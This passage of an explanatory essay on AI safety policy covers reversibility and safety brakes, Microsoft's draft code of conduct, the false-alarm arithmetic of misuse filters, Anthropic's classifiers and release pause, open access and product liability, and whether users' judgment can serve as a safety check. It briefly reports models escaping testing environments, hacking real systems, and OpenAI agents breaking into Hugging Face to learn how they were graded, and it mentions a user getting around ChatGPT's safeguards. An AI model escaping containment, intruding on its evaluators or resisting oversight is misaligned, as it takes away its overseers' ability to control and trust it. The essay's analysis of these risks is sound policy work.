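Designers can also make actions reversible. An agent can save a message as a draft, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or try out changes on a copy of a database, so that mistakes can be found while they are still easy to fix. Reversibility mostly protects against mistakes, because someone who intends harm will not undo it, although a delay on large payments might give a victim's bank time to react. Some actions can't be reversed. A confidential email can't be taken back once the wrong person has read it, nor can a dangerous answer once the user has read it, which is one reason for filters to act before the answer appears.

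If an agent does something it has no authority to do, somebody needs to be able to stop it. For systems that could do great harm, Microsoft proposes an external "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate them. The brake has to be outside the model because a control that needs the model's cooperation may fail when the model itself has gone wrong. This is already a practical problem. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped internal testing environments. Some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

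A mechanism for slowing or stopping an AI agent helps with both error and misuse, but only after a person or another system notices the problem. A steamboat engineer stood beside the engine and could hear it straining, but an AI agent may finish a task in seconds while its owner is doing something else, so the monitoring has to be automatic too.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has also tried to write down how a model should behave under human control. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models and invited comments for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long, as Revell notes in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

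The consultant Bas Hennis explains the main rules of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026). The code ranks first, the policies of business customers (which Microsoft calls "operators") second, and the user's preferences third. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) adds that it may not hide its reasoning. When a model works alone, it has an agreed stopping point and needs fresh authorisation to go past it. It should have only the access the task requires, and it should show people any operation with lasting effects before running it.

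By default, the model is not obliged to follow instructions it finds in a file, on a web page, or in a message from another AI system. This protects untrained users, who would not expect a web page to contain instructions for their agent.

The draft also requires a model to fail at its task if success would seriously violate the code. The engineer on watch had a similar power under the 1852 steamboat law, but the captain could overrule him. Under Microsoft's ranking, neither the business customer nor the user can overrule the code.

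For now, the code is a statement of intentions. Microsoft was not training its models on the draft when it published it, and planned a revised version around the end of the year to guide development from 2027. The code also does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so people using a Microsoft product may be talking to a model outside its scope. Hennis advises businesses to treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, not as a control. That seems right even once training starts, because a model trained to accept shutdown has only a learned tendency to do so, while the brake Microsoft proposed in December would work even if the training failed.

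### The argument from unlimited requests

There is a serious argument that foolproof design can never fully carry over to a general-purpose AI system. It goes like this:

1. To make a machine foolproof, designers must be able to list the dangerous actions in advance.
2. People can ask an AI system for anything they can put into words, so nobody can list the dangerous requests.
3. The same words can come from a nurse who wants to protect a patient and from a poisoner.
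4. To be safe, the system would therefore have to infer the user's purpose, which it cannot see.

Designers can often list the safe actions and forbid everything else, rather than trying to list every dangerous one. A defibrillator, for example, allows a shock only for certain heart rhythms. Permission limits for AI agents work the same way.

Restricting a general chatbot to a list of approved questions would remove most of its value. A company could build narrower systems instead. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems that "tend towards the domain specific" over an unlimited one with a high degree of autonomy. An assistant that discusses only medicines is easier to test than one that discusses everything, but people who want to poison someone will still use it, and most of a general chatbot's users would miss the other topics.

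The catastrophic harms that companies worry about fall into a few areas, and Fable's filters concentrate on cyberattacks, biology and certain kinds of AI development. People can phrase requests in unlimited ways, but this matters less than it seems to because a classifier can recognise a familiar danger in unfamiliar words, just as a spam filter catches messages that nobody has sent before. The main difficulty is a danger that nobody has thought of, because the developer will have written no rule for it. Weick had the same problem with the Ercoupe when he designed out the stall and left pilots with a high sink rate.

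For agents, the number of possible actions matters more than the number of possible requests. If an agent can only read, draft and send, its designers can examine each of those actions. If it can write and run its own programs, its possible actions are unlimited, and the designers have to limit where those programs run and what they can access.

Dual-use requests, which serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well, are hard to deal with. A nurse, a worried parent, a crime novelist and a murderer could all ask how much of a common heart medicine would kill an adult, in the same words. The wording alone can't show who is asking or why. Context helps, but users can lie about it. Anthropic gives examples of dual use from biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the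 toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

Instead of having the system work out each person's purpose, the developer can ask what would happen if it gave the same answer to everyone who sends the same words. If the answer is printed in a medicine's package leaflet, giving it to a poisoner adds little to what he could find out anyway. If the answer could help one malicious person in a million to kill thousands, it may be right to refuse all million, although nearly all of them are innocent. This policy requires an estimate of how much the answer adds and how bad the worst use would be.

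These safeguards also deny honest people some help because of what others might do with it. Some professionals can regain it through verified access, but novelists and worried parents cannot.

### What understanding adds

Supporters of built-in safeguards can reply that an AI system that understands requests can judge cases no interlock could, since a device such as a defibrillator measures only one thing. If a user says their grandmother took her tablets twice and then asks what dose is lethal, a chatbot can connect the two messages, list the signs of an overdose and advise calling a poison centre. It can also ask a question before it answers, or explain how a vaccine works without explaining how to grow the virus.

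Safeguards that rely on the system's understanding of the situation are very effective against user error. A user who means no harm has every reason to describe the situation truthfully, and the more the system understands, the better it can protect them. The remaining weakness is that the user may not know which facts matter.

The history of Fable 5's biology filter gives the reply some support in the case of misuse. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to exempt harmless uses, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retrained the filter. In August it announced that the filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in its tests. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory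 results or understand their symptoms.

Most of the requests the first filter blocked could be told apart from dangerous work once someone had written down the difference. That helped a patient asking about a blood test, but it could not help a virologist whose legitimate questions may look the same as a weapon-maker's. Fable still passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic looked to trusted access for the researchers who make them.

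In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with present AI systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. He still considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate for what is coming.

### Counting false alarms

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows why.

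Suppose users send a million requests, 10 of which are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The filter would stop 9 or 10 dangerous requests and block about 5,000 legitimate ones, which is more than 500 legitimate requests blocked for every dangerous one stopped.

The defibrillator avoids this problem even though its standard is looser. The heart association's task force would have allowed it to misclassify just under 1% of normal rhythms, nearly twice the error rate of this imaginary filter. But rescuers attach the pads only to people who have collapsed, so the device examines few healthy hearts. No bystander screens a public chatbot's users first, so its filter has to examine everyone.

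A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. The table compares three possible thresholds for the same million requests.

| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Expected number of dangerous requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate requests blocked for each extra dangerous one stopped |
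|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.05% | 8 | 500 | 63 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | 112,500 |

The last column matters most for choosing a setting. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops 1.5 more dangerous requests and blocks 4,500 more legitimate ones, or 3,000 legitimate requests blocked for each dangerous one stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only 0.4 more dangerous requests and blocks another 45,000 legitimate ones.

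How strict the setting should be depends on the harm. Suppose a wrongful block wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time. If each dangerous request would lead to a $500 fraud, only the loose setting is worthwhile, because the next step up would waste $3,000 worth of users' time for every fraud it prevents. If one dangerous request in a thousand would lead to a disaster costing $1 billion, stopping each one is worth $1 million on average, which justifies even the strict setting. A sensible developer would therefore set different thresholds for different dangers, and Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology at first makes sense on this reasoning.

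Passing blocked requests to a weaker model also lets a company afford a stricter filter, because most people who ask about a blood test will be nearly as well off with the weaker model's answer. If that lowers the cost of a false alarm from a dollar to ten cents, the strict setting costs $11,250 for each extra dangerous request it stops, rather than $112,500.

Human reviewers could not easily correct the filter's mistakes. At the middle setting, a reviewer who spent one minute on each blocked request would need about 83 hours to check them all and find the nine or ten that mattered. For many of them, the reviewer would also have to tell a nurse from a poisoner with no more information than the filter had.

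The example counts requests, but the danger also depends on how many dangerous answers each person needs. Someone whose project needs twenty can be caught on any of those requests, and the company can close the account after the first few, but the filter may miss the only request from someone who needs one answer. A filter therefore protects better against long, complicated projects than against the misuse of a single dangerous fact.

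### What the published figures add

Anthropic's 85% figure is useful, but it can't go straight into that table because it is a relative reduction. A fall from 20% of biology requests to 3% and a fall from 2% to 0.3% are both 85% reductions. The figure also covers all requests sent to the weaker model, whether or not the filter was right to send them there. Anthropic reported that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't tell us what share of that content it catches.

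Anthropic acknowledges that the filters make many mistakes. It calls the restrictions "intentionally broad" and tells people who use Fable for computer security to expect frequent switching, even though the model can help with routine security tasks. According to Anthropic's rules for verified users, its filters on public models may interrupt defensive work such as malware analysis.

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only for biology, AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, the areas where it had the fewest false positives as of September 2026. Security requests that it blocks at that stage are free, which suggests that the security filter was still less accurate. A biology student whose question is blocked by mistake may have to pay for it.

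### Waiting for better filters

A company dissatisfied with its filters can release a model with very broad ones, as Anthropic did in June, or delay the release. Anthropic chose to wait in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

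Eadicicco, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), describes the aim as making sure safety measures keep up with the pace of development. The same filter becomes less adequate as the model behind it improves, because each dangerous request that gets past it receives a more useful answer. In the example above, the 5% that the middle setting misses does more harm with every new model, even if the filter works as well as before.

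In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The pause is consistent with that view and required some sacrifice from Anthropic, but it is voluntary. Anthropic also sets the standard for its own filters and decides when it has met it, whereas American law sets the pass mark for child-resistant caps and a manufacturer cannot decide that a failing cap is good enough. Outside evaluators do now work inside Anthropic, with access like that of employees.

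Microsoft wants governments to take over part of that decision by setting standards for safety and robustness and testing the most advanced models against them before release. A public standard would make it harder for a company under commercial pressure to lower its own. The regulator would still have to decide how many virologists the safeguards may block in order to stop one person from making a weapon.

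## Open use, with responsibility enforced afterwards

Supporters of open use would let people use powerful AI models without first proving their competence or purpose, and would hold users and companies responsible for harm afterwards. The law treats kitchen knives in much the same way. Anyone can buy one, but criminal law punishes people who stab someone, and product liability law makes the manufacturer pay if a badly made handle snaps and injures the cook.

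### The danger of concentrated power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, argues that restricting AI could be more dangerous than sharing it. He was responding to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made impossible to misuse, so a company can promise safety only by keeping the full model to itself and offering the public a restricted service.

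Howard argues that restrictions on AI would be unnecessary if progress stalls, because liability law already copes with the misuse of ordinary technology. Howard also argues that restrictions would be dangerous if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, because the few people with full access could outcompete everyone else and grow stronger than the governments that regulate them.

He also doubts that restrictions would keep criminals out. A model is a file that someone can steal and copy. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. He would rather give security experts and biologists the same tools as attackers, trusting that most people will use AI "to create, and to protect".

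Howard returned to the subject in June 2026, when Anthropic was restricting other people's use of Fable 5 for AI research. He does not want AI to slow down, but he suggested that a leading lab wanting a slowdown should stop using its best model for AI research and give everyone else access (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said Anthropic had done the opposite and had widened the imbalance of power.

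Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could strengthen a few companies and US agencies while diverting money from fixing vulnerable computer systems. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* defends open-weight models as a tool for activists under authoritarian rule. A government that presses a company to close an activist's account still cannot recall a model she has already downloaded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also fears that too few people will control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

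Howard was right that companies would divide users into tiers, with Mythos for vetted users and Fable for the public. How much power this gives the companies depends on how far ahead they are and how long they stay ahead. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve these abilities for well-meaning people. If nobody can, restrictions do less to stop attackers than their supporters hope, and the power they give the leading companies won't last as long as Howard fears.

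Two of Howard's other premises look weaker now. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were still being evaluated broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. He also argued that society had time to learn before it regulated, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. After three years of very rapid progress, that estimate is a poor reason to delay regulation.

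### Protecting the targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a similar policy on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that society should concentrate on protecting the things attackers target. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. Asking a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm comes from the other steps the criminal combines it with. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the attack.

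These defences work no matter who or what wrote the email, so they cover emails that criminals write themselves and emails generated by open-weight models, which people can run without passing an account check.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the general strategy resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. It includes early warning systems, whistleblower protections, and access to AI for defenders. They reject the alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI. They think enforcing nonproliferation would require ever harsher measures because training methods are already widely known. If only a few companies could build models, one flaw might also expose every product built on the same model, much as computer worms once spread among Windows computers worldwide.

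A practical weakness of resilience is that somebody has to install the defences. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a flaw in a system, and many mid-sized companies cannot afford to keep up. Many systems stay unrepaired for months or years, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

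In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they expected automated tools for finding flaws to favour defenders, but they now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they call for urgent action. They still prefer defences against specific dangers to general restrictions on AI, but they want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

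### Watching accounts and punishing users

When no trained operator is there to turn people away, the provider can monitor how they use the system. Automated systems flag suspicious conversations, employees review some of them, and the provider can warn the user, close the account or call the police. This can catch misuse that a filter misses, because questions that look harmless separately may reveal a plan when someone reads them together. Providers publish reports about criminals they have banned, but a banned user can often return under another name or switch to an open-weight model.

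Banning a user also does nothing about a danger outside the chat. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations had raised concerns about violence. OpenAI says it considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented this, and a company that reported every violent conversation would report many people who were only writing fiction. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, whereas European law requires shops that sell ingredients for explosives to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

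Criminal law applies whether or not the offender used AI, so sending a fraudulent letter is still a crime if a chatbot wrote it. Serious offences usually require intent, so criminal law mainly deters deliberate misuse and has little effect on honest mistakes. It also deters only people who expect to be caught, and a thief who works from another country may not expect that.

Agents make intent harder to establish. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user chooses the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it. If someone asks an agent to find a competitor's prices and it breaks into the competitor's server, the user may not have intended any crime. The developer knows more than the user about the model's weaknesses, but doesn't know what this user asked for. The paper, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, concludes that responsibility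 should depend on each party's knowledge and control. It also argues that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for autonomous systems, because regulators can no longer assume that a person foresaw the risk and could have controlled it.

### Misuse that a maker should expect

Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from the company that made a defective product. The company has to allow for the uses in the instructions and for foreseeable misuse, meaning the careless or odd things people can be expected to do with the product.

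In *Moran v. Fabergé*, a 1975 Maryland case, a teenager tried to scent a candle by pouring cologne on it below the flame. The cologne caught fire and burned her friend's neck. Fabergé had not intended this use, but the state's highest court upheld the jury's verdict against the company. It was enough that Fabergé had printed no warning when it could foresee that its flammable cologne might come near a flame in a home.

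Courts are much less willing to make a company pay for someone else's deliberate crime. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies that made the type of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have sold it in a form that was harder to explode. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999 in *Port Authority v. Arcadian*, holding that the bombers had deliberately turned a safe product into a weapon and that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent this.

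The fertiliser makers could say that they had not foreseen the bombing. An AI company facing a similar claim would have a weaker defence on this point, because Anthropic and OpenAI test whether their models help with weapons and publish the results. The company could still argue that the criminal, who chose to commit the crime, is the real cause of the harm.

In many American states, the injured person must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a stricter filter. The court would then face the company's original trade-off between preventing harm and blocking innocent users. The company could defend itself more easily if it had measured its filter's mistakes and kept records of how it chose the setting.

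### When no doctor stands in between

A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn about a prescription drug by warning the doctor rather than the patient. American courts call this the learned intermediary rule. The doctor can understand a technical warning, knows the patient's history and decides whether the drug is worth the risk.

The rule has an exception when no doctor weighs the risks for the patient. In the 1960s Glynn Davis took a polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in Montana and became paralysed. The manufacturer had told the medical profession about this risk, which was about one in a million for an adult, but no doctor at the clinic weighed it for each person. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer therefore had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine. Makers of non-prescription drugs likewise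 have to warn the buyer, which they do on the label.

By analogy, an AI company could argue that warning the hospital is enough when doctors use its model to check prescriptions, since a professional reviews the result. It could not make that argument when a member of the public asks a chatbot about his tablets. An airline that puts the model in its customer-service chatbot is a poor substitute for the doctor as a reviewer, because it has no special knowledge of the model's weaknesses and none of its staff read the answer before the passenger does.

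Without an intermediary, the AI company would have to warn users directly, in words they can understand. A general notice that the system makes mistakes would not inform a patient about the dangers of methotrexate. Unlike a drug label, which can list the known dangers of one drug, a label for an AI system could not list everything that might go wrong in conversations on any subject. But the system can give a specific warning when a subject comes up, so a court might reasonably come to expect one. A warning also does not generally excuse a company that could reasonably have designed the danger out, so product law broadly follows safety engineers' preference for removing a hazard over describing it.

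### Europe's new product law

The European Union has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

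Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares an app seller's position to that of a kettle manufacturer. A faulty update can make the company liable, and so can a failure to provide security updates while it still controls the software. The directive also removes the old rule that claimants pay for the first €500 of property damage.

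A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can accept evidence that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. This could help a claimant who has no access to a model's training data or internal tests.

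The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses that its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable if a defect in it injured someone, but would not have to repay money that the agent lost. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

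The directive's rules may start to apply at different times in different countries. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, injured people generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under each country's rules on fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The gaps this left and recent incidents involving agents have prompted new calls for such a law. Jahangir (2026) discusses these calls with a supporter in the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing the directive back, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who said,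 "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### American cases over chatbots

American courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability traditionally covers physical goods and not the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the case.

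Foreseeable misuse is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in California in August 2025. They say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and discussed methods with him. OpenAI replied that he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, which its terms forbade, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Under the reasoning in the cologne case, a rule in the terms of service would not settle the matter, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some distressed teenagers to break its rules. The family would still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to the death.

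Causation is easier to prove for some products than for others. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts transport, where investigators can often trace a crash to a faulty part, with social media, whose effects researchers still dispute. Liability will probably work less well when a chatbot talks to a lonely person for months, which is more like the social media case, than when an agent deletes a company's files, which is more like the crash.

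### The steamboat owners who could not pay

The United States tried to make steamboats safer through liability in 1838, before it licensed any engineers. The law made boat owners clearly liable for damage and exposed crew members to manslaughter charges if their negligence killed someone. It also made an explosion prima facie evidence of negligence, so a court would presume carelessness unless the owner showed otherwise. Claimants did not have to prove what had gone wrong inside a boiler that the explosion had destroyed. The European directive's presumption about obvious malfunctions is a similar modern rule.

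Few people sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes to lawsuits at the time and the poverty of many owners. Most boats belonged to partnerships or groups of part-owners rather than limited-liability companies, so the owners' personal wealth had little legal protection, but this didn't help a claimant if the owner's main asset had been the boat. The study found no measurable effect of the 1838 law on explosions.

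The 1838 law also relied on inspections that barely worked, so the result reflects the whole law and does not prove that liability can never improve safety. Owners persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence in 1852, which suggests that it bothered them more than the number of lawsuits would imply. But a rule that favours claimants has little effect if the defendant cannot pay.

Liability should work better on the largest AI companies than it did on steamboat owners, because these companies can pay for ordinary injuries and injured people are now more willing to sue. But a two-person firm that sells an agent is in much the same position as the owner of a single boat. A volunteer who publishes a modified open-weight model is too, and may also be hard for a court to find.

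### Harm too large or too late to compensate

The main objection to open use is that punishment and compensation come after the harm. This is tolerable for a broken window, but money cannot bring back the people a pandemic kills, and the person who started it may be dead or impossible to identify.

Limited wealth also weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A $100 million safeguard that halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the company only $5 million, so the company has little financial reason to buy it.

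Compulsory insurance is one reply. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 after the *Sultana* disaster, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they burst. An AI insurer could charge more for a model with weak safeguards, so the company would pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. But boiler insurers could learn from many similar explosions, while AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Insurers also have limited funds. The United States requires nuclear plants to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but caps the industry's total liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accident.

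The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed acting earlier, by awarding extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. This would punish the company while it could still pay for the risk it took. The proposal depends on such near misses happening in public, and on juries judging how much worse the harm might have been.

Mandatory reporting would reveal more safety incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law restores part of the ship engineer's duty to tell the inspector about a bad boiler. However, liability can discourage reporting, because an honest report may become evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation regulators ease a similar conflict by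 generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system.

The remaining reply is to build defences before dangerous abilities spread, which takes time. In April 2026 the security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that only about six months remained before open-weight models changed the situation. Anthropic restricted Mythos partly to allow time for this work, so restricting access and building defences need not conflict.

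Supporters of openness answer that the restrictions can hold defenders back. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that curbing open models could leave society less prepared for cyberattacks. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open models give defenders the same kind of tools as attackers. Hugging Face has an interest in this conclusion because it distributes such models. Still, the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software do need tools they can afford. IAPS recommends that governments fund the search for flaws in that software, because its maintainers often lack both the money and access to models like Mythos.

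## Can an untrained user's judgment serve as a safety check?

The three approaches rely on the user's judgment to different degrees. Licensing assumes that training improves it. Foolproof design assumes that designers cannot rely on it, even in trained users. Open use assumes that ordinary judgment is good enough for most purposes and that the law can deal with the exceptions. Researchers can test these assumptions because they are claims about how people behave.

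### The fusion generator

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that a powerful AI system is not safe if its safety depends on the user asking the right questions. In his thought experiment, someone asks a future language model for a fusion generator that a hobbyist could build at home. The design works, the inventor publishes it, and cheap, clean power spreads around the world. The inventor never asked whether people could turn the generator into a bomb. They easily can, and the model would have said so if asked, but nobody can take back the plans once they are public.

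Wentworth reasons that people want powerful AI largely for problems too complicated to solve alone. A user facing such a problem cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, so he does not know which questions would reveal the danger. A system that relies on his questions for safety is therefore least safe on the problems where it is most useful. A table saw also depends on its user for safety, but anyone can see the danger of the blade.

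The inventor means well and the model works as intended, so this argument is about error, although the error gives a weapon to people who intend misuse.

Relying on designers is also safer because they have to think of a danger only once, while users have to think of it every time. If a million people use a system and each has a 99.9% chance of remembering a crucial question, about 1,000 will forget it. This matters little when forgetting wastes someone's afternoon, but with the generator, one careless inventor is enough to cause a disaster.

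Most requests are nothing like the generator, though. Someone who asks about a tax form can foresee much of what might go wrong, and a mistake will mostly harm the person who asked. People have also made many dangerous technologies safer while staying in charge of them, by studying accidents and building tools that catch mistakes. An inventor who doubts his own judgment can ask an engineer to review the plans. These are good replies for common, limited harms, because people can learn from those harms. They are weaker for irreversible harms, since the first accident may do serious damage before anyone can learn from it.

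### Whether the AI could raise the question

The model in the story could have identified the danger, but nobody asked. A developer could train models to warn users about serious dangers without being prompted, or have a second program check how people might misuse each design before the user sees it. A stricter system would withhold the design until the user's answers showed that he understood the consequences. These measures are consistent with Wentworth's argument, which supports foolproof design more than a ban on powerful AI.

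*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes something similar for agents. An agent should notice when a request breaks no safety rule but is ambiguous enough that it should challenge the user or ask a person to check. The paper warns that today's systems may be reluctant to do this because they tend to flatter users and follow instructions. It offers a framework and does not test whether such challenges work.

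AI systems can already list hazards, with mixed results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64% of a language model's answers about hazards contained something useful, and another in which at most 37% of the accident scenarios that leading models wrote were valid. Newer models probably do better. Siddique's main concern is that an AI's list narrows what human reviewers look for. He estimates, from theory rather than measurement, that reviewers would spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking what the AI had found, leaving little for what it had missed.

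Siddique suggests that reviewers analyse the hazards themselves before they see the AI's list. A safety engineer can do that, but a hobbyist who wants cheap electricity mostly can't, which brings back Wentworth's problem.

Even a good warning has to change what the user does. Medicine offers the best evidence on whether it will.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine that they or someone else had fallen ill at home. Three doctors had written ten cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

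The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of three chatbots. The rest, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases to the models with no participant involved.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it read the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
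| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

Participants left out symptoms, so the models named the right conditions less often than when they read the whole case. Participants then ignored many of the correct suggestions. A chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

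Members of the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used chatbots. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while participants with chatbots did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and more symptoms came out later in just seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some participants did notice a chatbot's mistake and steer the conversation away from it.

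These results support Wentworth's premise that users often don't know which facts matter. They also suggest that an AI system has to do more than mention the danger, since the participants' answers left out many conditions the chatbot had named.

The models are now old, and a current one would probably ask better questions. But a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Llama 3 did best when it read the whole cases, yet it was no better than the others when participants had to describe the symptoms. The participants were also acting from a script. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a script says, but may be too frightened or confused to describe it well.

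### Doctors who had taken a course

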